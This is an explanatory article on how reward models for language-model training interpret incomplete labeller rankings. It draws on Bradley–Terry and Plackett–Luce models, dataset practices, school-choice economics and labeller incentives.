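# Inferring labellers' true preferences from partial rankings in reward-model data

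## How reward models learn from rankings

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores to train the language model because nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The labellers who supply these comparisons often see several responses at once and rank only some of them. Developers must then decide what a missing rank means, and in particular whether an unranked response counts as worse than the ranked ones. Economists have studied the same question in school choice, where families list only some of the schools.

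### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, either a single question or a whole conversation so far, and a response is the text the model returns. A labeller is a person, or in some projects an AI judge, who compares responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The labeller preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

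Developers use such judgments in a three-stage training process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. Developers first train the language model to imitate answers written by people. Labellers then compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the last stage, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how rewards can also come from other sources, such as demonstrations or explicit goals. Comparisons suit language models because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing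 an ideal one.

About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, and the reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. To gather comparisons faster, the researchers showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time and asked for a ranking. A full ranking contains six pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For a fixed prompt, r(y) is the number the model gives to response y.

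The last stage of training rewards the language model for high-scoring responses but penalises it for moving far from where it started. In the ideal solution to this trade-off, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. Because of the exponential, a modest mistake about what labellers meant can greatly change what the finished model writes. With β = 5, a response whose reward is too high by 0.5 becomes about 12 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored rivals.

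### True preference and the evidence for it

A labeller's true preference is the order they would give the responses after reading each one carefully and following the instructions. Nobody observes this order directly, so developers rely on labels, which are sometimes poor evidence of it.

Labels vary between people and over time. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The sample is small, but the researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out of their tests because agreement was so low.

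An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that labellers cannot easily check their own labels afterwards. Fifty participants each chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response under a heading that presented it as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. The original choices may still have been sound, since a person can pick the better text and forget it a moment later. But a labeller's willingness to defend a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

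Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that for some prompts there is no preference to find. People asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often produce an answer on the spot. They accept that many labelling tasks probably do tap a stable preference, especially when one response is clearly better. Inferring a true preference is therefore workable for a factual question where one response is wrong, but less reliable for two careful replies on a political dispute.

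### Reward plus noise

To get from inconsistent labels to a reward, researchers use a random utility model. It supposes that each response has a fixed reward, that on any given occasion the labeller perceives that reward plus some random noise, and that the labeller ranks responses by what they perceive:

perceived utility of y = r(y) + noise

A labeller will then usually put the response with the higher reward first, and will slip more often when two rewards are close.

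The probability of a slip depends on the shape of the noise. The standard choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, with an independent draw for each response. It leads to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers b to a:

P(b over a) = exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(b)) + exp(r(a))]

If r(b) = 2 and r(a) = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the labeller prefers b with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The 73% agreement rate in the InstructGPT data offers a rough sense of scale. If every pair were equally hard and labellers erred independently, each labeller would have picked the higher-reward response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6.

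Training uses this formula to search for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Each label "b over a" raises r(b) and lowers r(a), and the change is larger when the current rewards make that label less probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know the same formula as the binary logit. This shared model is one reason methods from school choice can carry over to labelling.

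The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula from a pair to a full ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains, and at each step the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write this for K responses as a product with one factor per step. For three responses, the probability of the ranking "b, then a, then c" is

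exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(b)) + exp(r(a)) + exp(r(c))] × exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(c))]

With rewards of 2 for b, 1 for a and 0 for c, the first factor is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 and the second is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. Their product is 0.49, so the labeller returns the correct order about half the time. The reverse order, "c, then a, then b", has a probability of about 2%. With only two responses, the product reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

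Developers who have full rankings can fit the Plackett–Luce model directly, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does, or break each ranking into pairs and use Bradley–Terry, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Fitting the rankings directly makes better use of the same data, but Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the right rewards as data accumulate, provided Plackett–Luce is true and the reward is a linear function of known features.

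The random utility model has two limits that matter for incomplete rankings. First, Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the model cannot separate a weak preference from no preference at all, or from a habit such as favouring whichever response comes first. Second, when labellers disagree, one reward per response cannot match all of their true preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley–Terry training then orders responses by the chance that a random labeller prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative, given unlimited comparisons and a freely chosen reward for each response. A response's place therefore depends partly on which alternatives it is compared with, so a rule that adds or drops comparisons can change the final order even if no labeller's preferences change.

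### Added constants and irrelevant alternatives

Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. If the rewards in the example above were 102, 101 and 100 instead of 2, 1 and 0, every probability would stay the same, because the common factor exp(100) cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. Researchers choose the constant by convention. Zhu and colleagues constrain the model's parameters to sum to zero, while Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that labeller-written answers scored zero on average. Neither convention adds information about quality, so a reward of zero does not mark the border between acceptable and bad responses. The fact that a labeller left a response unranked can therefore be evidence only of how it compares with others, not of whether it is acceptable.

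The Plackett–Luce model also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. In the example, the labeller picks b first with probability 66.5% and a first with probability 24.5%, a ratio of 2.72. Without c, the probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%, and the ratio is still 2.72. According to *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026), Plackett–Luce is the only random utility model with this property. Pairwise data cannot confirm that IIA holds, because, as the mathematical psychology paper *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* shows, other kinds of noise produce the same probabilities for pairs. A reward model can therefore fit pairs perfectly and still be wrong about longer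 lists.

People's choices between texts often violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If dogs and cats are equally popular, people should choose "dog" half the time, whether or not "feline" is an option. A model that gives all three messages equal rewards predicts that people will choose "dog" only a third of the time.

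The same researchers then showed that the error can reverse a learned order. Their one prompt asked whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, and it chose a fuller answer about 70% of the time however many were on offer. When each training query held one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query held one short answer and three fuller ones, accuracy fell below 50% and the short answers tended to get the higher reward. Simple arithmetic explains the reversal. If the exponential of a fuller answer's reward is 1, the exponential of a short answer's reward must be 0.43 for it to win 30% of the time against one fuller answer, but 1.29 to win as often against three. The experiment relied on simulated labellers and a single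 prompt, although the researchers report similar results with other prompts.

AI judges can break IIA as well. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), adding a near-copy of an existing option shifted the log-odds between the original two options by 0.36 when the copy came last in the list and by 0.57 when it came first. The shift would be zero under IIA. Unrelated options moved the average by at most 0.05.

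### When the ranking stops early

So far, we have assumed that the labeller ranks the whole shown set, meaning all the responses they see for one prompt. Migali and colleagues consider this unrealistic when there are more than two options.

Suppose a labeller sees four responses, a, b, c and d, and returns only "b, then a". Four responses make six pairs, and the labeller has stated the order of only one, b over a. Most people would also infer that both b and a are better than both c and d. That adds four comparisons the labeller didn't state (b over c, b over d, a over c and a over d). The order of c and d is unknown either way.

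The assumed comparisons carry most of the information. Of the 24 possible orders of four responses, 12 agree with the stated comparison, but only two agree with the assumed comparisons as well. Some standard statistical models assume the stronger reading. For example, Migali and colleagues define top-h feedback as a list of the items that hold the first h places in the labeller's full ranking. Whether "b, then a" fits that definition depends on why the labeller stopped at two, which we can't tell from the answer alone. The labeller may have judged c and d to be worse, the form may have had room for only two names, or the labeller may have grown tired before reaching d.

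In pairwise training, an assumed comparison affects the rewards in the same way as a stated one, unless the developer gives it less weight. If the labeller never read d, and d is actually the best of the four responses, then two of the four assumed comparisons are false, and both push d's reward down.

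## Finding out why responses are unranked

To interpret a list such as "b, then a", a developer needs to know which responses the labeller saw, what the form asked for, and how much of the labeller's answer was stored. Published datasets differ on all three points, so in some a missing comparison is good evidence that a response is worse, and in others it is no evidence.

### Subset rankings and top-k lists

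Statisticians distinguish two ways to read the same ranked list. A subset ranking orders some of the items and carries no information about the others. A top-k list orders k items and places all the others below them. Someone who has eaten at only two of a town's four restaurants can give a subset ranking of those two, while someone who has tried all four and names their two favourites in order gives a top-2 list. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, write a subset ranking as a₁ ≻ … ≻ aₖ and a top-k list as a₁ ≻ … ≻ aₖ ≻ the rest, where ≻ means "ranks above".

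The two readings lead to different formulas. As a subset ranking, "b, then a" has the Bradley–Terry probability of b over a. As a top-2 list from the shown set a, b, c and d, its Plackett–Luce probability is

exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(b)) + exp(r(a)) + exp(r(c)) + exp(r(d))] × exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(c)) + exp(r(d))]

Suppose the rewards are 2 for b, 1 for a, and 0 for both c and d. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the list a probability of 73%, and the top-2 formula gives 35%. If d's reward is instead 3, the highest of the four, the Bradley–Terry probability is still 73% because the formula doesn't include d, but the top-2 probability falls below 3%. A developer who treats the list as a top-2 list will therefore conclude that d is almost certainly not that good, while one who treats it as a subset ranking will conclude nothing about d.

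*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) defines a top-k list relative to the set of responses shown, so the listed responses rank above only the other responses in that set. A developer can therefore use a top-k list only if they have stored the whole set, including the unranked responses.

### Full rankings with ties

Asking for a full ranking leaves the fewest gaps. The labellers for InstructGPT rated each response separately from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set of four to nine. Rating every response first made them less likely to leave one entirely unread. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training. If a labeller sorted nine responses into three tied groups of three, the researchers would keep 27 of the 36 pairs as stated comparisons, drop the nine tied pairs, and have none to infer. They also told labellers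 to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, which removes a whole set of responses at once.

Each stored ranking in OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset from more than 13,500 volunteers, combines several volunteers' rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a page on which volunteers dragged two or more replies into order, with instructions to read every reply. The project's settings required three rankings of each set of replies. The project merged these by ranked pairs, a voting method that accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that contradicts those already accepted.

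The merged order can contain a comparison that most volunteers rejected. Suppose three volunteers return the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single order can satisfy all three majorities. If the method accepts the first two, the published order is A-B-C. A developer who splits that order into pairs will train on "A over C", although only one volunteer ranked A above C.

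OpenAI's CoVal dataset, available on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, records the responses that participants found unacceptable, and their reasons, separately from the rankings. According to OpenAI, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked several responses to each of up to 20 prompts. One participant, judging replies on whether people should stop eating beef, rejected two together for imposing an opinion, a reason that a ranking alone would not have recorded.

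### One best response, or the best few

Choosing one response from several is quicker than ranking them all. Meta used this format for Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* as the largest open-source multilingual preference dataset. Its 3,603 annotators, from five countries, each picked a favourite from sets of four responses. If an annotator picks b from a, b, c and d, that gives three comparisons, b over each of the others. The three comparisons among a, c and d are missing because nobody asked for them, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that the order of the unchosen responses is impossible to determine.

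The dataset's headline figure of 233,319 comparisons counts each choice as one comparison. By the same measure, Zhang and colleagues credit PRISM with 27,172 comparisons, the number of times its participants received a set of responses. Splitting Meta's choices into pairs would give about 700,000 comparisons, but the three pairs from each choice would all depend on the same reading of the responses.

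A single choice is a top-k list with k = 1. The form allows only one choice, so even the second-best response goes unranked. The labeller considers that response worse than the chosen one, but the difference could be small or large.

Longer top-k lists are common in elections. In the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, voters could rank five candidates, but roughly a third named only their favourite. *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* (Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin, 2014) uses these ballots and assumes that every voter had a full ranking in mind, setting aside the case where people have not seen all the items. We cannot tell from the ballots whether this assumption is right, because a voter who knows of only one candidate and a voter who dislikes the other four may fill them in identically.

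Sometimes a programmer decides in code how to treat unranked items. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to rank the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. Its code also merges partial rankings by ranked pairs, counting each ranked gene as better than each unranked one and making no comparison between two unranked genes. This is sensible if the model compared every gene and listed the best, but not if it left some out of the comparison.

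### Pairs with a tie option

Arenas are websites where visitors write a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers side by side and vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons on Chatbot Arena, the best-known example: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The first two rank the answers, and a tie means their quality is equal or nearly equal. "Both are bad" is a judgment of absolute quality and doesn't rank the answers, since one bad answer can be much worse than another. A reward model that learns only from comparisons can't use that vote directly.

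Researchers commonly keep only the decisive votes. *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI judges, used 7,738 Chatbot Arena records, of which 814 were ties and 1,494 were "both are bad". Leaving these out removed 30% of the human labels, although counting ties as half a win for each side led to the same qualitative conclusions. *ResponseRank* (2025) also ignores ties when training and testing on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four annotations each, where about 26% of annotations are ties.

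Developers also discard weak preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that labellers for Meta's Llama 3 marked the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The developers then merged the top two levels and discarded the other two. Liu and colleagues propose keeping such labels as numbers between 0 and 1. A tie is 0.5, which pulls the two responses' rewards together during training. In their experiments, replacing some decisive labels with ties improved the reward model. Using 0.5 makes sense when a labeller declared a tie, but not when nobody compared the responses, because then there is no reason to pull their rewards together.

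Some forms do not allow ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators had to prefer one of two long reports, and a majority of at least three people decided each pair. A labeller who sees no difference must still pick one, so a tie shows up only as disagreement between labellers.

### Ratings and AI judges

PRISM participants rated responses instead of ranking them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave 1,500 people a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. Scores for four responses give an order for all six pairs, except pairs with equal scores. These comparisons are inferred, since nobody asked participants which of two responses was better, and a one-point gap may only reflect imprecise placement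 of the slider.

According to Tang and Feng, academic researchers often score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring. With five responses, this keeps one of the ten possible pairs. The other three responses are missing from the data, so anyone who uses it later may mistake the remaining pair for the full set that was shown.

In that workflow a reward model replaces the labeller, and language models now often do the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) replaces human annotators with a language model that scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses ListUltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 training examples whose order comes entirely from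 a reward model's scores. OpenAI has compared participants' reasons for their rankings of four responses with the explanations of its AI ranker, the Model Spec Ranker.

AI judges are cheap enough that their judgments can quickly outnumber people's. For the Chatbot Arena records in *DIAL*, 21 AI judges supplied about 300,000 decisive judgments, compared with 5,430 from people. People still supply the preferences in the large public collections, such as the votes in the arenas and the choices in Community Alignment.

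An AI judge can return a complete ranking on request. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompts the judge to rank every response and mark ties with an equals sign. If a judge still omits a response, that is most likely because it failed to follow the format, not because it rated the response poorly. Judges also differ widely in how readily they declare ties. The 21 judges in *DIAL* declared ties in 0.2% to 17.5% of cases on the Chatbot Arena records, and the researchers excluded another model that declared ties more than half the time on every dataset.

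### Reasons for a missing rank

Often the labeller never had the chance to rank a response. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) analyses the latest large release of arena votes, which covers 53 models. These form 1,378 possible pairs, but each prompt has a vote on only one pair. In PRISM, the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds to answer. If every first round had four responses and every later round had two, the dataset would contain 70,366 rated responses. It contains 68,371, about 2,000 fewer. In OpenAssistant, 52,159 of 66,497 conversations consist only of an opening prompt with no replies yet.

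Unread responses are harder to detect, because a labeller can submit a complete ranking without reading everything. Some researchers check how long the labeller took. *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected votes at a machine learning conference and online, counts a vote only if the visitor had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. The study of long reports flagged any pair that an annotator finished in under three minutes, when the expected time was 10 to 15 minutes. A fast vote is good evidence that someone did not read everything, but a slow vote is weaker evidence that they did, since people also leave pages open while doing something else.

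Labellers may also leave without voting. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, lets users continue a conversation before voting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that the arena's July 2026 release has 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 reactions. A user who didn't vote on a turn may have been undecided, planned to vote later, or closed the page. The researchers dropped turns without votes along with the ties, which is safer than counting a missing vote as a tie.

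The table sets out what each reason permits a developer to infer, and what evidence could identify it.

| Why the response has no rank | What one may infer | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller never saw it | Nothing about its quality | A log of the shown set |
| A cap left no room for it | It is worse than every ranked response, if the labeller used the places for the best ones | The instructions, and lists that fill every place |
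| The labeller judged it worse | It is worse than every ranked response | A mark for rejected responses, or instructions to list only the best |
| The labeller considered it tied | It is close in quality to the response it tied with | A tie button or equal ranks in the original data |
| The labeller did not read it | Nothing about its quality | Very short reading times, or failed attention checks |
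| The labeller stopped early | It is worse than the ranked responses if the labeller read everything and worked down from the best; otherwise little or nothing | The order in which the labeller placed responses |
| The developer discarded its rank | Whatever the original label stated | The data before filtering |

Economists call the assumption that unranked options are worse than ranked ones, along with some further conditions, "weak truth-telling". An analyst who assumed it would treat all seven rows alike.

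### Missing at random and not at random

When a developer cannot identify the reason for each gap, it still helps to know what the gaps depend on. Statisticians call a comparison missing at random if, after accounting for the recorded data, its absence does not depend on how good the responses are, and missing not at random if it still does. Data can be missing at random without being missing by pure chance. In PRISM, for example, after the first round of each conversation, the software continued only with the model that the participant had rated highest. The other models' later answers are missing because of the participant's preferences, but an analyst can account for this because the dataset includes the ratings that excluded them.

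Arena pairs are missing at random when the platform draws the models by a known rule, but not necessarily when users choose them. In the French data, 19% of decisive votes came from pairs that users had chosen. A user may choose a pair because they already suspect that one model is better, and the data do not record that suspicion.

Discarded ties are missing not at random, because labellers declare more ties when two responses are close in quality. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, and the labeller declares a tie whenever their perceived utilities differ by less than 0.5. Under the usual noise model, the better response wins 62% of the time, the worse one wins 18%, and the rest are ties. If the ties are discarded, the better response wins 77% of the remaining comparisons, compared with 73% if the labeller always had to choose. Discarding ties therefore preserves the order of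 the responses but increases the apparent reward gap from 1 to 1.23.

Ignoring unranked responses can also distort the stated comparisons. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, if a labeller lists their top two and these are a and b, Plackett–Luce gives b first place with probability 67%, not the 73% that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. The response with the lower reward tends to reach the top two when the labeller perceives it unusually favourably, which brings the probability closer to 50%.

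If comparisons are missing at random, weighting can help. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, study shoppers who consider only some of the products on sale. They warn that analysts who ignore this will confuse exposure with taste. Their method uses each product's recorded features to estimate the chance that a shopper considered it. It then multiplies the two chances for each pair and gives rarely observed pairs more weight. If shoppers consider one wine 90% of the time and another 20%, the chance for the pair is 18%, so each comparison between them counts about 5.6 times (1/0.18).

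Multiplying the two chances assumes that whether a labeller considers one response is independent of whether they consider the other. Labellers who read down a page break this assumption. If 80% read response c, 50% read response d, and nobody reads d without reading c, then 50% read both, not the 40% that multiplication gives.

Weighting also cannot correct for a comparison the person never made. Chen and colleagues test their method on purchases from an online wine shop, treating each kind of wine a customer bought as preferred to each kind they did not buy. Some customers may never have noticed the wines they did not buy, and so never compared them with the ones they bought. A different weight only changes how much such a comparison counts in the estimate.

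## What the assumption says and what could justify it

Weak truth-telling assumes three things about a labeller who sees a, b, c and d and returns "b, then a". The ranked responses are in true order, so the labeller prefers b to a. The labeller prefers both to the unranked responses, c and d. The decision to stop at two did not depend on the labeller's preferences. Fack, Grenet and He (2019) set out these assumptions in *Beyond Truth-Telling* for students applying to schools, the setting where economists have used weak truth-telling most.

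### Three readings of one list

Weak truth-telling is a weaker assumption than strict truth-telling, under which people rank every option in true order. It is stronger than the most cautious reading, under which the list is a subset ranking and only the order within it is true. Fack and colleagues call this a partial preference order.

| Reading of "b, then a" | What follows about the true order | Orders still possible, out of 24 |
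|---|---|---|
| Strict truth-telling | Nobody would return this list, because it omits c and d | 0 |
| Weak truth-telling | b is better than a, and both are better than c and d | 2 |
| Only the order within the list is true | b is better than a | 12 |

A short list is inconsistent with strict truth-telling unless the person had a reason to stop where they did. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) describes a version with such a reason. Students rank every school they prefer to having no place and omit the rest. The equivalent in labelling is an instruction to rank every acceptable response. The list "b, then a" would then mean that c and d are unacceptable, which is a stronger claim than weak truth-telling makes.

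The claim about list length is the easiest to overlook. Che and colleagues write that weak truth-telling "lacks a solid theoretical foundation" because it requires this claim. A developer who only wants to know whether c is worse than a doesn't need the claim, but one who wants to estimate rewards may. Labellers might, for example, rank from the best response down and stop whenever the next one is long, because long responses are tiresome to place. Everything they leave out is then worse than everything they rank, but if a is the long response, it never appears second. With rewards of 2 for b, 1 for a, and 0 for c and d, a should come second in 58% of the rankings that begin with b under the Plackett–Luce model. An analyst who never sees it there will estimate a's reward too low, even though every inferred comparison is true.

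Some links between list length and preference don't bias the estimated rewards, as long as the analyst uses lists of every length. For example, a labeller might list every response that meets some fixed standard, so that good sets of responses produce longer lists. Under Gumbel noise, each remaining response still has its usual Plackett–Luce probability of taking the next place, whether or not the response that takes it meets the standard. Bias arises when the decision to stop depends on which response comes next, and not only on how good it seems.

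### Why applicants might rank truthfully

The case for trusting school applications rests on deferred acceptance, a procedure that many cities and countries use to assign students. Each student first applies to the top school on their list. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, such as the best test scores, until it is full, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, which compares them with the students it has provisionally accepted and may reject some of those students to make room. The process ends when no school rejects anyone. Schools ignore how high a student ranked them, so a student rejected by their first choice competes for their second as if they had listed it first. Students therefore lose nothing by listing a competitive school first, provided that they can list as many schools as they like for free. Economists call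 a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Boston's former system was not strategy-proof, because it favoured students who had ranked a school higher. A student rejected by their first choice could therefore miss out on a place at their second that they would have won by ranking it first.

Strategy-proofness means that no ranking does better than the truthful one, but others may do just as well. Fack and colleagues give an example with two students and three schools that have one place each. The first student likes school 1 best and has priority at all three schools, so they are certain to get school 1 whatever they rank below it. The second student likes school 2 best, then school 1, then school 3. Since they can't get school 1, they lose nothing by submitting "school 2, then school 3". Weak truth-telling would then wrongly imply that they prefer school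 3 to school 1.

Fack, Grenet and He (2018), in *Online Appendix to Beyond Truth-Telling*, prove that strict truth-telling is the only equilibrium if listing more schools carries no penalty and every combination of preferences and priorities is possible, so that no student can rule out admission anywhere. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no student would want to depart alone. The proof works through a student's list one place at a time. There is some chance that the student has top priority everywhere and gets whatever they list first, so they should list their favourite first. There is also some chance that everyone else wants that school and the student has the lowest priority there but the highest everywhere else. They then get whatever they list second, so that choice should be truthful too. The same reasoning continues down to the last school.

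The result fails for some students if listing a school carries any burden, which could be a fee, a limit on the form or the effort of thinking about another school. If a student is 99% sure of a place at one of their first three choices, a fourth helps them only 1% of the time. If the fourth school is worth 0.5 to them and having no school is worth 0, listing it gains them 0.005 on average, so even a burden of 0.01 is enough to make them leave it out.

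None of this supports weak truth-telling. When both conditions hold, students submit complete lists, so there are no unranked schools to interpret. When the conditions fail, students may leave out a school they love but have no hope of entering, and surveys of applicants confirm that some do. Fack and colleagues tested weak truth-telling on data from Paris and rejected it in favour of a less demanding assumption. The cautious reading is better supported, because students who avoid strategies that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats will rank the schools they list in true order, even when listing is costly.

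Csató and Tóth (2020), in *University rankings from the revealed preferences of the applicants*, derive partial preference orders from 16 years of Hungarian university applications. Their data also show how incomplete records can undermine the stronger reading. For 2001 to 2014, if a student listed more than six programmes, the records kept only the first six and the one that admitted the student. For someone admitted to their ninth choice, the seventh and eighth are missing, and weak truth-telling would place both below the ninth, although the student ranked them above it.

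Good incentives also don't guarantee truthful answers. Che and colleagues report that 19% of applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology submitted rankings that went against their own interests. Some ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

### From applicants to labellers

The main strategic reason for an applicant to omit a favourite is that applying would be hopeless. Labellers don't have this reason, because they can't be turned down by a response and putting b first doesn't reduce their chance of getting anything else. Weak truth-telling is therefore more plausible for labellers than for applicants.

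But applicants have a stake in their rankings that most labellers lack. A student who ranks schools carelessly may spend years at the wrong one, while a labeller paid by the task earns the same for any ranking that passes the developer's checks. In Fack and colleagues' model, students weigh the benefit of listing another school against the burden of doing so. A labeller paid by the task gains almost nothing from ranking another response, so even a little extra effort is reason enough to submit the shortest list allowed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes this problem in its model of labelling, where annotators choose how much effort to make and the company cannot observe it.

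Pay can also reward speed directly. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey covers many kinds of data work and does not measure how people rank responses. Still, a labeller who is short of time has good reason to stop early or leave some responses unread.

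Labellers also differ from student applicants in whose wishes they report, since students say what they want for themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or have authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

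The labellers' role affects how a developer can check an omission. If labellers extend the designers' judgment, the designers can rank the unranked responses themselves. If labellers provide evidence about facts, an expert can rank them. But if labellers have authority, no one else can correct their answers, and the developer has to ask them where the unranked responses belong. In the first two roles, a labeller can be sincere but wrong. A chemist and a novice may both honestly leave out an answer about solvents, but the chemist's omission is better evidence that the answer is bad.

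Developers could try to supply the missing incentive with money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design one for comparisons. Under their assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays as much. But each person compares just one pair, so the scheme doesn't reward a labeller for deciding honestly which of several responses to leave unranked.

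### Labellers who want to steer the model

Some labellers care about the result, because they will use the model or want it to favour their views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may gain by misreporting once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Bradley–Terry training in effect applies the Borda count, because it orders responses by how often they beat a random alternative. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Voters can therefore help their favourite by ranking its closest rival lower than they honestly would.

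Weak truth-telling makes this manipulation easy. Suppose a labeller's true order is b, a, c, d, and they worry that a will overtake b. If they honestly return "b, then a", the developer credits a with wins over c and d. If they return "b, then c", the developer credits a with no wins and records a loss to c. The second list says only that b is better than c, which is true. The developer introduces the one false comparison, c over a, by inferring it from a's absence. A developer who read the list cautiously would learn less but would not be misled.

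Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who misreport pairwise preferences to influence the final model. They prove that two existing methods for learning from people with diverse preferences can be manipulated. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

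Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can do k times worse than the best possible model, measured by the labellers' average welfare. With 40 labellers, it could achieve only 2.5% of the possible benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

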